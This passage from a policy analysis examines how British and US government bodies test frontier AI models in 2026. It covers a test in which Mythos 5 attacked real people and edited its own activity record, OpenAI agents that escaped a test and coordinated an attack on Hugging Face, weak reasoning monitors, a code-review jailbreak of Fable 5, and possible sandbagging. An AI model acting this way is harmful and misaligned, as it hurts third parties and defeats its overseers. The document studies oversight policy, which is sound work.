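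The July test revealed an important behaviour that AISI had not set out to look for. AISI argued that it exists to uncover exactly this kind of behaviour, "surfacing it in a controlled evaluation", but nobody was controlling the part of the evaluation in which the behaviour occurred.

The institute could have kept most of the useful realism with less risk. The agents needed the internet to download tools, but a tester can supply tools in advance or allow connections only to approved sites. Zero Energy had no internet connection and still produced the institute's most alarming capability result. The institute later built 100 simulated scenarios to study the behaviour and ran eight models through them. Other models made the same kind of attack as Mythos 5, without endangering anyone. In September AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra made such attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI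 models.

Mythos 5 wrote that its victims were fake when they were real. This also weakens the usual objection to simulations, which is that a model that knows its victims are fake might spare real ones. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to treat misconduct as important evidence even when the model has said its surroundings are simulated.

Testers may still need real people to answer some questions about deception. They could recruit volunteers to maintain a dummy project and let the agents try to fool them. Medical researchers expose people to risk on similar terms, with consent and a limit on the danger. The maintainer in July had not consented. The institute also created a risk that the developers' ordinary customers did not pose, because the public could not get either model in the configuration it tested. That is very hard to justify when a closed test would have answered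 most of the same questions.

### What a government tester owes the public

The first duty is containment, and it has to work even when the model misbehaves, a principle AISI (2026) now accepts. It also has to work when staff make mistakes, such as the faulty prompts in July and the setup error in Zero Energy. Australian government guidance, *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), cautions testers against relying solely on prompts or a model's own safeguards. It recommends limiting an agent's permissions, working out beforehand how the agent could misuse them, and testing the emergency shutdown. British practice also matters abroad. In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) count similar bodies in 10 other countries, often set up with British help.

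Live supervision can supplement limits on the network but cannot replace them. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning may accept a bad justification. Anthropic concluded that its after-the-fact monitor would probably have missed one of the company's incidents for this reason. Supervisors also need records that the agent cannot change, since the agent in the July incident edited its own public activity. According to Lowenstein, the institute at first had only summaries of Mythos 5's reasoning, which it warned might be less faithful than the original. The full text was available for the later study. A government should agree with the developer on access to the full reasoning before a test starts, when neither side has an incident to explain.

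The institute handled disclosure fairly well. It told GitHub before it told the public, published within a week and described its own errors. But a future incident might be more embarrassing, or involve a company whose cooperation the institute badly wants. A fixed deadline for telling victims and the public would make disclosure depend less on the good judgement of whoever is in charge.

Liability is less settled. Lowenstein considers breach of a platform's terms the most immediate legal ground for a claim, and also lists the use of false identities to mislead real people. Whether the agent understood that the people were real would not by itself determine legal intent. If the malicious code had got through, the government body that had removed the filters and the American company that had built the model could each have blamed the other. The government chose to run the test, and a volunteer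 programmer harmed by it should not have to work out which of the two to sue. The government should probably compensate victims first, then recover the money from the developer if the developer was at fault.

An independent review would let outsiders check the institute's account, which was published with some parts redacted. METR is a sensible choice because it is also reviewing the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents and can compare all three. But the institute chose its own reviewer and negotiated the scope of the review. The findings would be harder to dismiss if the reviewer reported to Parliament and had a right to see the full record.

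Without such a body, developers may become the main check on how the government tests their models. OpenAI responded to the incident by promising to review its arrangements for outside testing, including requests for internet access and the conditions for stopping a run, according to CyberScoop. The review is reasonable, but it also gives a company more say over how the government tests its product.

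## The US testing programme: from company agreements to a classified threshold

Like Britain, the United States began by asking developers for early access to their models. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in 2024 with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement standards. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a second arrangement, which gives a leading role to the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic intelligence service. His order is public, but the threshold at which it applies to a model, the testing procedure and the list of organisations that get models early are secret.

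### From two companies to five

The 2024 agreements gave NIST access to each company's major new models before and after release. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the agreements did not provide for public reporting of the tests or cover other frontier developers. NIST reports that its testing unit, then called the US AI Safety Institute, carried out a joint pre-deployment test with its British counterpart.

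In June 2025 the unit became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Department of Commerce told it to develop evaluations with defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence officials. The department also told CAISI to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", so the body that tests American companies' models also defends those companies' interests abroad.

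On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their agreements to fit the administration's priorities. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* therefore counted all five major American labs as taking part, though it left Meta out of the five. In August Meta disclosed that one of its models had breached another company's systems during safety testing (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026).

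CAISI gets models before release and can keep assessing them afterwards. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers "frequently" supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, for the same reason the British institute wants them. The word "frequently" suggests that CAISI has tested some models only with their safeguards on, so its results could understate what those models can do. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, where testers can draw on secret knowledge of weapons or attacks. Evaluators from other parts of the government may take part, and a group of specialists called the TRAINS Taskforce gives regular feedback.

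By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models. NIST gave the total but did not list the models, risks or results, so outsiders cannot judge how thorough the testing was.

Some of CAISI's known findings concern Chinese models. It concluded that DeepSeek's model underperformed on accuracy, security and cost efficiency, according to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026). CAISI and the British institute also found that the safeguards on Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, did not stop the model from attempting cyberattacks. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, cited that result in a letter to the Commerce Department. Both findings are useful, but CAISI also has the job of promoting American AI, so its criticism of Chinese models would be more convincing if it routinely published comparable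 results for American ones.

### Section 3 of the executive order

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, after postponing an earlier draft in May. The signed order gives the government up to 30 days to review a model, down from 90 in the draft. Accounts differ on the more important question of whether testing under the draft was mandatory. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* described it as mandatory, while Record of Record (2026) reported on the day of the postponement that the review would have been voluntary.

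Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), covers the release of frontier models. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which leads civilian cyber defence, 60 days to build the new system and required them to consult the director of NIST, among others. The section does not name CAISI, although four weeks earlier the Commerce Department had presented CAISI as the industry's main point of contact for testing.

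Clause (a) creates a classified benchmarking process, a set of secret tests of what a model can do in a cyberattack. A model that crosses a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The order says the NSA director shall make "such a determination" after consulting other officials. That could mean setting the threshold, judging a particular model against it, or both. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reads it as both. Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company has no clear right to learn why its model crossed the threshold.

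Clause (b) allows a developer under the voluntary framework to first ask the government whether a model still in development is covered, but does not require it to ask.

If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". A trusted partner is an organisation that gets a powerful model before the public does, usually to strengthen its defences. Under the order, the 30 days end when trusted partners get the model, though press reports often describe them as ending at public release. If a company planned to give a model to selected banks on 31 March and to everyone on 1 May, the government could have it from 1 March. The order sets no limit on how long the banks could then have it before everyone else.

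Thirty days is probably enough to run existing tests, since the British institute spent four days testing GPT-6.2 Astra. But it is far too short to build a new test as hard as Zero Energy if the existing ones prove too easy.

The developer and the government also choose the trusted partners together. The stated purpose is to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure such as power and water, but the order gives no criteria for choosing one utility or software company over another.

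Under clause (c), nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for a new model. A developer can therefore decline to take part and still release its model. But the disclaimer covers only Section 3, and the government has other powers. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend two of its most advanced models. After that, a company might reasonably wonder what would happen if it declined. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system.

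The Congressional Research Service raised more practical doubts in July, noting that a major developer might refuse to take part or that the government might define covered models too narrowly. The order also relies on existing budgets, and the service found it unclear what resources the benchmarking would get.

### The framework that companies can read

The agencies finished the framework by their deadline. It is a seven-page document dated 31 July, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), which summarises a government letter and index of records. White House staff went through it with companies on 4 August. Forlini reported that day in *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) that only a select group of companies would know the details. The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* lists Anthropic,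 OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among them.

Most of what the public knows about the framework's contents comes from unnamed people who spoke to the news site Axios. In Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), they say the framework defines a covered model as a closed model (one whose developer keeps the trained parameters private) with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment, few employees can use it, and detailed logs record who does. Officials from several offices share the work.

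The storage rules address the Congressional Research Service's warning that a government holding sensitive details of many models becomes a target for thieves. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. Testing late makes the results more relevant, because a later checkpoint can be much more capable, as Mythos Preview's was, but it leaves the developer less time to fix whatever the testers find.

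Excluding open-weight models is harder to defend. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released, so testing before release matters more for it than for a closed model. In an article that Protect Democracy (2026) later submitted as a court exhibit, Mark MacCarthy argued for including these models. The best argument for leaving them out is probably that a voluntary American review would delay American open-weight models while Chinese competitors kept releasing theirs. But that is a reason to make the review quick, and CAISI can still test the Chinese models after release, as it did with Kimi K3.

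Smaller companies have a different complaint. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out that a firm that was not at the August meeting may have to decide whether to join a scheme whose terms it has not seen. Its larger competitors OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already commented on a draft, according to The Next Web. Nolan reported that critics fear Washington may be quietly deciding who gets a head start. It is also unclear whether any foreign government, including America's allies, could become a trusted partner, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

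### The lawsuit

Protect Democracy, a non-profit that works against authoritarian government, requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask for federal records. It sued four agencies on 1 September. The government released 132 pages that month, but they revealed the framework only "very partly", according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). The two sides then reached an agreement, as The Information reported, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request.

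The government refused even the narrower request on 30 October. It had found 30 records totalling 60 pages and withheld them all. The records are the framework, a draft executive order from May that discusses legal authority, and 28 messages to AI developers about which trusted partners officials had cleared to receive a covered model early.

The first of those messages is dated 25 June, five weeks before the framework, so officials were clearing partners before they had finished the rules. The government said it withheld the names because they came from confidential customer lists. If companies mostly became trusted partners because they were already customers of an AI developer, the system probably favours large firms. A rural hospital, or a volunteer who maintains widely used software, may have had no way to become a partner.

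The government's legal grounds also seem inconsistent with its earlier statements. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) quotes a White House official who said in August that being unclassified did not mean the government would "broadcast them to everyone". But in October the government withheld the framework partly under the exemption for classified national security information. The framework may contain some classified passages, or officials may have classified it later. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the exemptions as of 6 November.

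### Why CAISI stopped publishing

The public might have learned more about the testing from CAISI's research, but CAISI has stopped publishing it. The best evidence for this is an Associated Press report from November, carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), which also found that CAISI had no permanent leader.

The evidence on who made CAISI stop publishing reports is weaker. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the Wall Street Journal reported in June, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while they implemented the executive order. In August, Khanna, a member of Congress, wrote to the Commerce Department asking it to justify blocking the reports. His letter shows that he believed the account, but does not independently confirm it.

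A short pause in publishing would have been reasonable, because detailed scores might have revealed where the NSA was about to set its threshold. But the agencies finished the framework by 1 August, and CAISI was still not publishing in November.

Other events suggest that CAISI has lost influence. In April the White House removed its new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. In May the Commerce Department took details of the three new testing agreements off its website without explanation. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argues that American vetting now has little influence on outcomes. In the autumn officials asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). By then CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence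 (CAISSI). Informal reporting is a problem for a testing body because outsiders cannot tell whether anyone changed a finding before it reached the White House.

### How much has to be secret

The government has good reasons to keep the tests secret. If the NSA announced that a model counts as covered once it can break into a certain kind of power-station controller, a hostile state would learn which attacks worry American officials most. A developer that wanted to avoid review could train its model to fall just short on those tasks and restore the skill after launch. Even an honest developer might spoil a published test by accident, because the tasks would end up in training data and the model could repeat answers it had seen. The White House has argued more generally that national security tests may contain classified information, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued*.

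Protect Democracy does not dispute this in its complaint and says it is not seeking the benchmarks or thresholds. It wants the text of the framework, the names of the companies taking part, the terms on which they do so, and the criteria for giving or refusing access to a model.

The two sides therefore disagree mainly about procedure, where the argument for secrecy is much weaker. An attacker gains little from learning who reviews a model or how a company can contest a decision. There is a stronger reason to withhold the names of trusted partners, since a thief might target an organisation known to hold an unreleased model, but this does not justify withholding the criteria for choosing them.

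Secret procedures also make favouritism easier to hide. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* accuses the administration of retaliating against AI companies that set limits on the use of their technology. Whether or not that is fair, a company that officials turn away cannot show that they favoured a rival if it has never seen the rules. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes a wider shift in which decisions about who may use these models move out of open politics. Another article among Protect Democracy's exhibits warns that White House discretion may "harden into the permanent structure of frontier AI governance".

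The government could keep the tasks and the threshold classified while publishing the framework and the criteria for trusted partners, much as exam boards publish the syllabus and the appeals procedure but not the next exam paper. Congress could then oversee the system without learning anything that would help an attacker.

### Research centres as outside assessors

Publishing the criteria would not show whether the secret tests are any good. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. Its proposal, written by Mingyan (Iris) Liu, would have the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres as assessors. Universities, non-profits or companies run these centres for the government under long-term arrangements. There are 42 of them, sponsored by 12 agencies,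 according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*.

Liu names four candidates, including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. A centre would assess the model, and cleared federal officials would make the final decision. The government already divides work similarly when it approves cloud computing services. NIST would separately publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does.

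The centres are attractive mainly because they do not depend on developers for funding. Their agreements with their sponsors restrict outside work, so they avoid the conflict of interest that private auditors face. They also have secure buildings and technical staff.

Liu acknowledges that another assessor would take time and resources, but considers this manageable because the centres already work under defence contracts. Time may be a bigger problem than money. An assessor that needs ten days to repeat the work would use a third of the 30-day window, unless it tests alongside the NSA. Specialists are also unavailable for other defence work while they test models.

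Another weakness of the proposal is that the centres are independent of the developers but much less independent of the government. Liu counts their working relationships with the agencies responsible for the benchmarks as an advantage, and in practice they are. But the NSA is part of the Defense Department, which would appoint and pay the people checking the NSA's work. Such a centre would probably catch an honest technical error, though it might be slower to tell its sponsor that officials had set the threshold to suit a favoured company.

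A separate proposal, the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, would create a new centre under the Commerce Department. This would make the assessor somewhat more independent of the NSA, and the centre could compete with industry for staff. But it would have to be built from nothing, so the existing centres could start much sooner.

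### Risks other than hacking

The benchmarks in Section 3 measure only cyber capability, so they would not flag a model that is mediocre at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon. The leaked definition of a covered model refers to national security risks in general, which might be broader, but Stanciuc describes the tests as cybersecurity assessments.

CAISI is the obvious body to test for the other national security risks. Its agreements cover more than hacking, and it can call on specialists from across the government. But since it stopped publishing, outsiders have had no reliable way to tell whether it is testing new models for biological risks, or what it has found.

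Dangerous behaviour by the models themselves is another gap. The OpenAI models that escaped from a test in July attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Protect Democracy's complaint, outside investigators found that roughly 1,200 agents had coordinated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. A hacking benchmark could show that a model could carry out such an attack, but not whether it would start one without being asked. Protect Democracy objects that developers and evaluators working on this problem cannot know whether the government's framework tests for it. OpenAI and the investigators published detailed accounts of the incident within about six weeks.

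Neither arrangement is designed to catch everyday harms such as unsafe medical advice or unfair decisions about job applicants. The Congressional Research Service sees the order as part of a shift in federal policy from making AI systems safe towards making them secure. It notes that a bill before Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, would require evaluations of certain models before deployment.

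## The June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI models

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models it had just released and persuaded OpenAI to hold back one it was about to release. Ten days before the first of these steps, President Trump had signed the executive order, which said it did not create a mandatory licence for new models. Both companies' models were in use by 9 July, and a White House official denied that the government had approved anything.

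### From the launch to the return

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5, but classifiers (smaller AI systems that screen for dangerous requests) diverted questions about hacking and biology to an older model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to members of Project Glasswing, its programme for cyber defenders. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that about 200 firms already had access to Mythos models through Glasswing.

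At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department. The letter barred foreign nationals from using either model without a licence, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that night. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said the company had about 90 minutes' notice, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*.

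Two weeks of talks followed. On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of named organisations. Fable 5 remained unavailable even though it had stronger safeguards, presumably because officials could vet a short list of users but not the whole public. The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

OpenAI had meanwhile been showing officials its next model, GPT-5.6. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, asked the company to release it first to a small group of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. A source explained to Axios that GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability.

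OpenAI began the limited preview on 26 June with around 20 organisations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI argued that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from defenders as well as ordinary users. The company also judged that the model fell short of OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, GPT-5.6 Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack on its own.

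CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, then ran further tests, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July, OpenAI announced that it would release the model to everyone on 9 July. A source told Axios that the administration had given a "green light". A White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions rested entirely with the companies, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

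The denial is hard to believe. OpenAI said it had received a green light, and Lutnick had told its chief executive, Sam Altman, or at least let it be known, that he wanted every relevant part of the government to test and approve the model.

### Is using a model an export?

The June letter was an "is informed" notice, which lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, tell one company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The notice takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new rule normally requires. Commerce had regularly used these notices to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The department had never before used export controls to restrict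 access to an AI model.

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Commerce had relied partly on a regulation about military-intelligence uses by people from certain countries, including Russia and China, and partly on a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* found the regulation an odd basis for a ban on foreigners of every nationality. Commerce did not identify any military-intelligence use for the models.

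A more basic problem was that the export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country only if the company "releases" the technology. Someone using Fable 5 types a question and receives an answer, but never sees the model's weights, the trained parameters that a rival would need to run a copy. BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

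The government could answer that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the replies. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that this is probably not enough, because the same rules exempt compiled programs, even though engineers can sometimes recover the source code from them with enough effort.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the authority plausible on the narrower theory that some of a model's answers, such as working attack code, might themselves be controlled technology. That theory would justify blocking those answers, but it would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters could not block them, which was what the two sides disputed. Rozenshtein also noted that in January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, because the controls had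 not traditionally covered it.

An article in Just Security had predicted that courts would immediately block any permit scheme without a plausible basis in statute. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, but Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, before a court could block them. OpenAI had received only a request, so it had no order to challenge.

### The evidence from Amazon

Commerce gave no specific reason in the letter. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave the fullest public account of the government's case. He said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused when officials asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model. He described the technique as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon".

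The partner was Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The technique had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Anthropic later added that Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of them, a detail missing from the first statement.

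Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight it tested could write the same exploit, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The eight included Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. If this is right, the ban barely reduced what a foreign attacker could do. Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in reaching that conclusion, but other researchers could check it with little effort if they had Amazon's report.

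The government's later explanations added little. In July a congresswoman asked Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. Kessler told the House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, as S&P Global (2026) reported. When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that assessment was CAISI's job. He also confirmed that no other department had reviewed the letter before it went out, and said the law did not require such a review.

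CAISI tested both the original and the repaired safeguards, and Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI had stopped publishing its work, so the public has only Anthropic's word for this. If Anthropic's account is accurate, CAISI thought highly of safeguards that another part of the same department had treated as a threat to national security.

### What the companies changed

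Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

The company also promised to give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, warn it faster about serious jailbreaks, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a shared voluntary standard. Some of this continued existing cooperation, and it is unclear whether officials demanded any of it in return for lifting the controls.

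OpenAI was vaguer. Altman said the company had made "many changes" during its talks with officials but did not name any (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*). Other developers therefore could not learn from either case what they would have to do to satisfy the U.S. government.

### Testing a model and deciding its release

Before Fable 5's public launch, the US government, the British institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking its safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak. But the testing did not settle what would happen if someone later found a narrower one, and nobody had agreed who would decide.

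A tester can establish that a jailbreak works, what it unlocks and whether other models already offer the same thing. But expertise in hacking is not enough to decide whether to withdraw the model, because that decision depends on how much extra risk the public should accept and on what hospitals, programmers and security teams would lose without it.

Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a proposal for scoring jailbreaks. Testers would score how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attacker needs and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score close to zero for added capability. It might score higher for ease, since it amounted to asking for a code review. The proposal sets no score at which a developer must recall a model, so two experts could agree on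 all four scores and still disagree about whether to recall it.

The June dispute also concerned only one kind of risk, that users would get past the filters. Less than four weeks after Commerce lifted the controls, Mythos 5 attacked strangers during the British institute's test without being told to.

### The case for an emergency power

Supporters of executive power can argue that cyberattacks spread faster than governments can make rules. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. If someone discovers how to unlock those abilities, criminals may use the method within days, while a new regulation takes months and a new law longer. They can also argue that the developer is a poor judge of whether to withdraw the model, because it loses revenue by doing so, and that, unlike most dangerous technologies, a model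 on the company's own servers can be switched off everywhere at once.

Many critics of the June order accept much of this. Anthropic wrote on the night of the ban that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair statutory process. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, would consider giving the president a temporary power to restrict models.

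Both models were off within hours in June, so such a power can work quickly. But export controls fit the job badly. If Anthropic had been able to verify users' citizenship, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* pointed out that the order would not have stopped an American user from passing the answers abroad. The order did cut off the defenders who were using Mythos 5. It also locked out Anthropic's foreign staff, and Rozenshtein warned that this could exclude researchers needed to fix the problem.

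An export ban would not have helped in July, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test and attacked another company. The government probably needs a way to stop a dangerous model quickly, but it should be one that lawmakers designed for that purpose.

### The case against any approval

The R Street Institute, which favours free markets, and others object in principle to approval. Their economic argument is that a frontier model earns its best returns in the first few months, before competitors catch up. Willison (2026) quotes Ball's version, in which every week of delay shortens the period when a company recovers the cost of training. Foreign customers may also decide that an American model is too unreliable to build on. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* warns that buyers will switch to other suppliers even if those suppliers' products are worse.

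The political argument is that if a company cannot earn money until officials agree, those officials can ask for things that have nothing to do with safety. The James Madison Institute fears that a government could begin with reasonable conditions and end by controlling what models may output. The R Street Institute adds that any later administration can now use export controls in the same way.

The delays were fairly short. GPT-5.6 spent 13 days in limited preview, which would be about a tenth of a four-month sales period. Fable 5 was unavailable for a little longer, and Anthropic also had to explain to customers why they could no longer use it. Neither episode lasted long enough to show whether foreign buyers would leave.

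There was reason to suspect a political motive for the June order. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, and by March the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the order. A commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected that officials were using the law to hurt a company they disliked.

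But two weeks later the government also restricted OpenAI, with which it had no such feud, so spite is a less convincing explanation for the whole episode. Spite could still explain why Anthropic got an order that shut down its product, while OpenAI got a request and kept some customers. The treatment might instead have differed because Fable 5 was already public. Nobody outside the government can tell, because officials never published a standard that both companies had to meet.

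The events are also a problem for people who want no approval system. Trump's order had already said it was not creating one, but officials still intervened both times, using an unofficial procedure because there was no official one.

### Ball and Conner on secret approval

Ball and Conner come from opposite political camps, but both concluded that the government had created a licensing system without admitting it. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), Ball argued that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company must do to get approval. Ball has joined OpenAI, so he has an interest in the rules, though he first complained about the order on the day Trump signed it.

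Conner is more worried about favouritism. In the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he imagines officials giving the Republican Party early access to a powerful model before an election and refusing it to the Democrats. They might also hold back one company's model while allowing the release of a model from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. Conner does not claim that either has happened, but he argues that the public would not find out if it did.

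The objections to having no safeguards and to requiring a licence both apply to this position. A company faces the delay and political risk of a licensing system but gets no published standard, written reasons or appeal. The public cannot tell whether the officials checked anything useful.

OpenAI had worked with the administration since before the Anthropic ban, shown officials what its model could do and strengthened its safeguards, but officials still asked it to limit the launch. The White House later said it had given no permission. Developers can appeal against a refusal, but an appeal is very hard when officials say they made no decision.

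Defenders of the improvised system could fairly point out that it resolved both cases in under three weeks and let officials discuss an unrepaired jailbreak without publishing it. Altman expected the next review to go much more smoothly. That may be true for OpenAI, whose staff now know whom to call, but a smaller company would have to start from nothing. Participation is also difficult to call voluntary. According to S&P Global, Kessler told the House committee that developers now understood that BIS could restrict their models if they ignored the voluntary route.

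### Putting review into law

A law could apply the same standard to every developer and make officials justify their decisions. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee that questioned Kessler, objected that private letters were replacing transparent rules. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, calls for a standard way of evaluating models and for remedies proportionate to the problem. Under that approach, officials in June might have given Anthropic a deadline to block Amazon's technique and ordered a shutdown only if the company missed it. According to Sacks, officials did first ask for a repair, but there was no agreed procedure for deciding whether the model needed one.

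Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, have made the most direct proposal for mandatory review. Their bill would require developers to submit their most powerful models to the Department of Energy for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations and sets fines starting at $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*.

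The FRONTIER Act focuses more on developers' own precautions and on emergencies. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House on 23 July with four colleagues. It would require developers to publish information about their models and manage their risks, with duties that depend on company size, according to Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

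The government could also issue an emergency order against a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer could ask for a fast hearing, where the government would have to justify the order, and could then go to a federal court in Washington. Congress would receive a copy of every order. Breaking an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

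Under this procedure, Anthropic could have presented its comparison of the eight models, and officials would have had to explain why Fable 5 was worse. A court case might have taken longer than the 18 days of talks, so a company losing money every day might choose to negotiate anyway. But officials would negotiate more carefully if they knew a judge might ask for their evidence.

The bill may have a gap. It would make the emergency order the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. When Lutnick withdrew the June controls, he cited "diversion risks", the danger that a controlled product reaches someone who should not have it, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. A future administration might argue that diversion is a separate ground and go back to sending private letters.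 *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* also objects that the bill would override existing state laws on frontier models and that it drops the whistleblower protections in the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a broader related proposal.

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act after OpenAI disclosed its models' escape. The bill would require the largest developers to be able to shut down their models, and the Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so. Descriptions of when the department could act differ. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* refers to a model that causes catastrophic harm, while a supporter quoted in Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill* refers to a credible risk of it. In June, nobody had reported any harm from Fable 5, so the department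 could not have acted under the first description. Under the second, its power to act would have depended on whether Amazon or Anthropic was right about the jailbreak.

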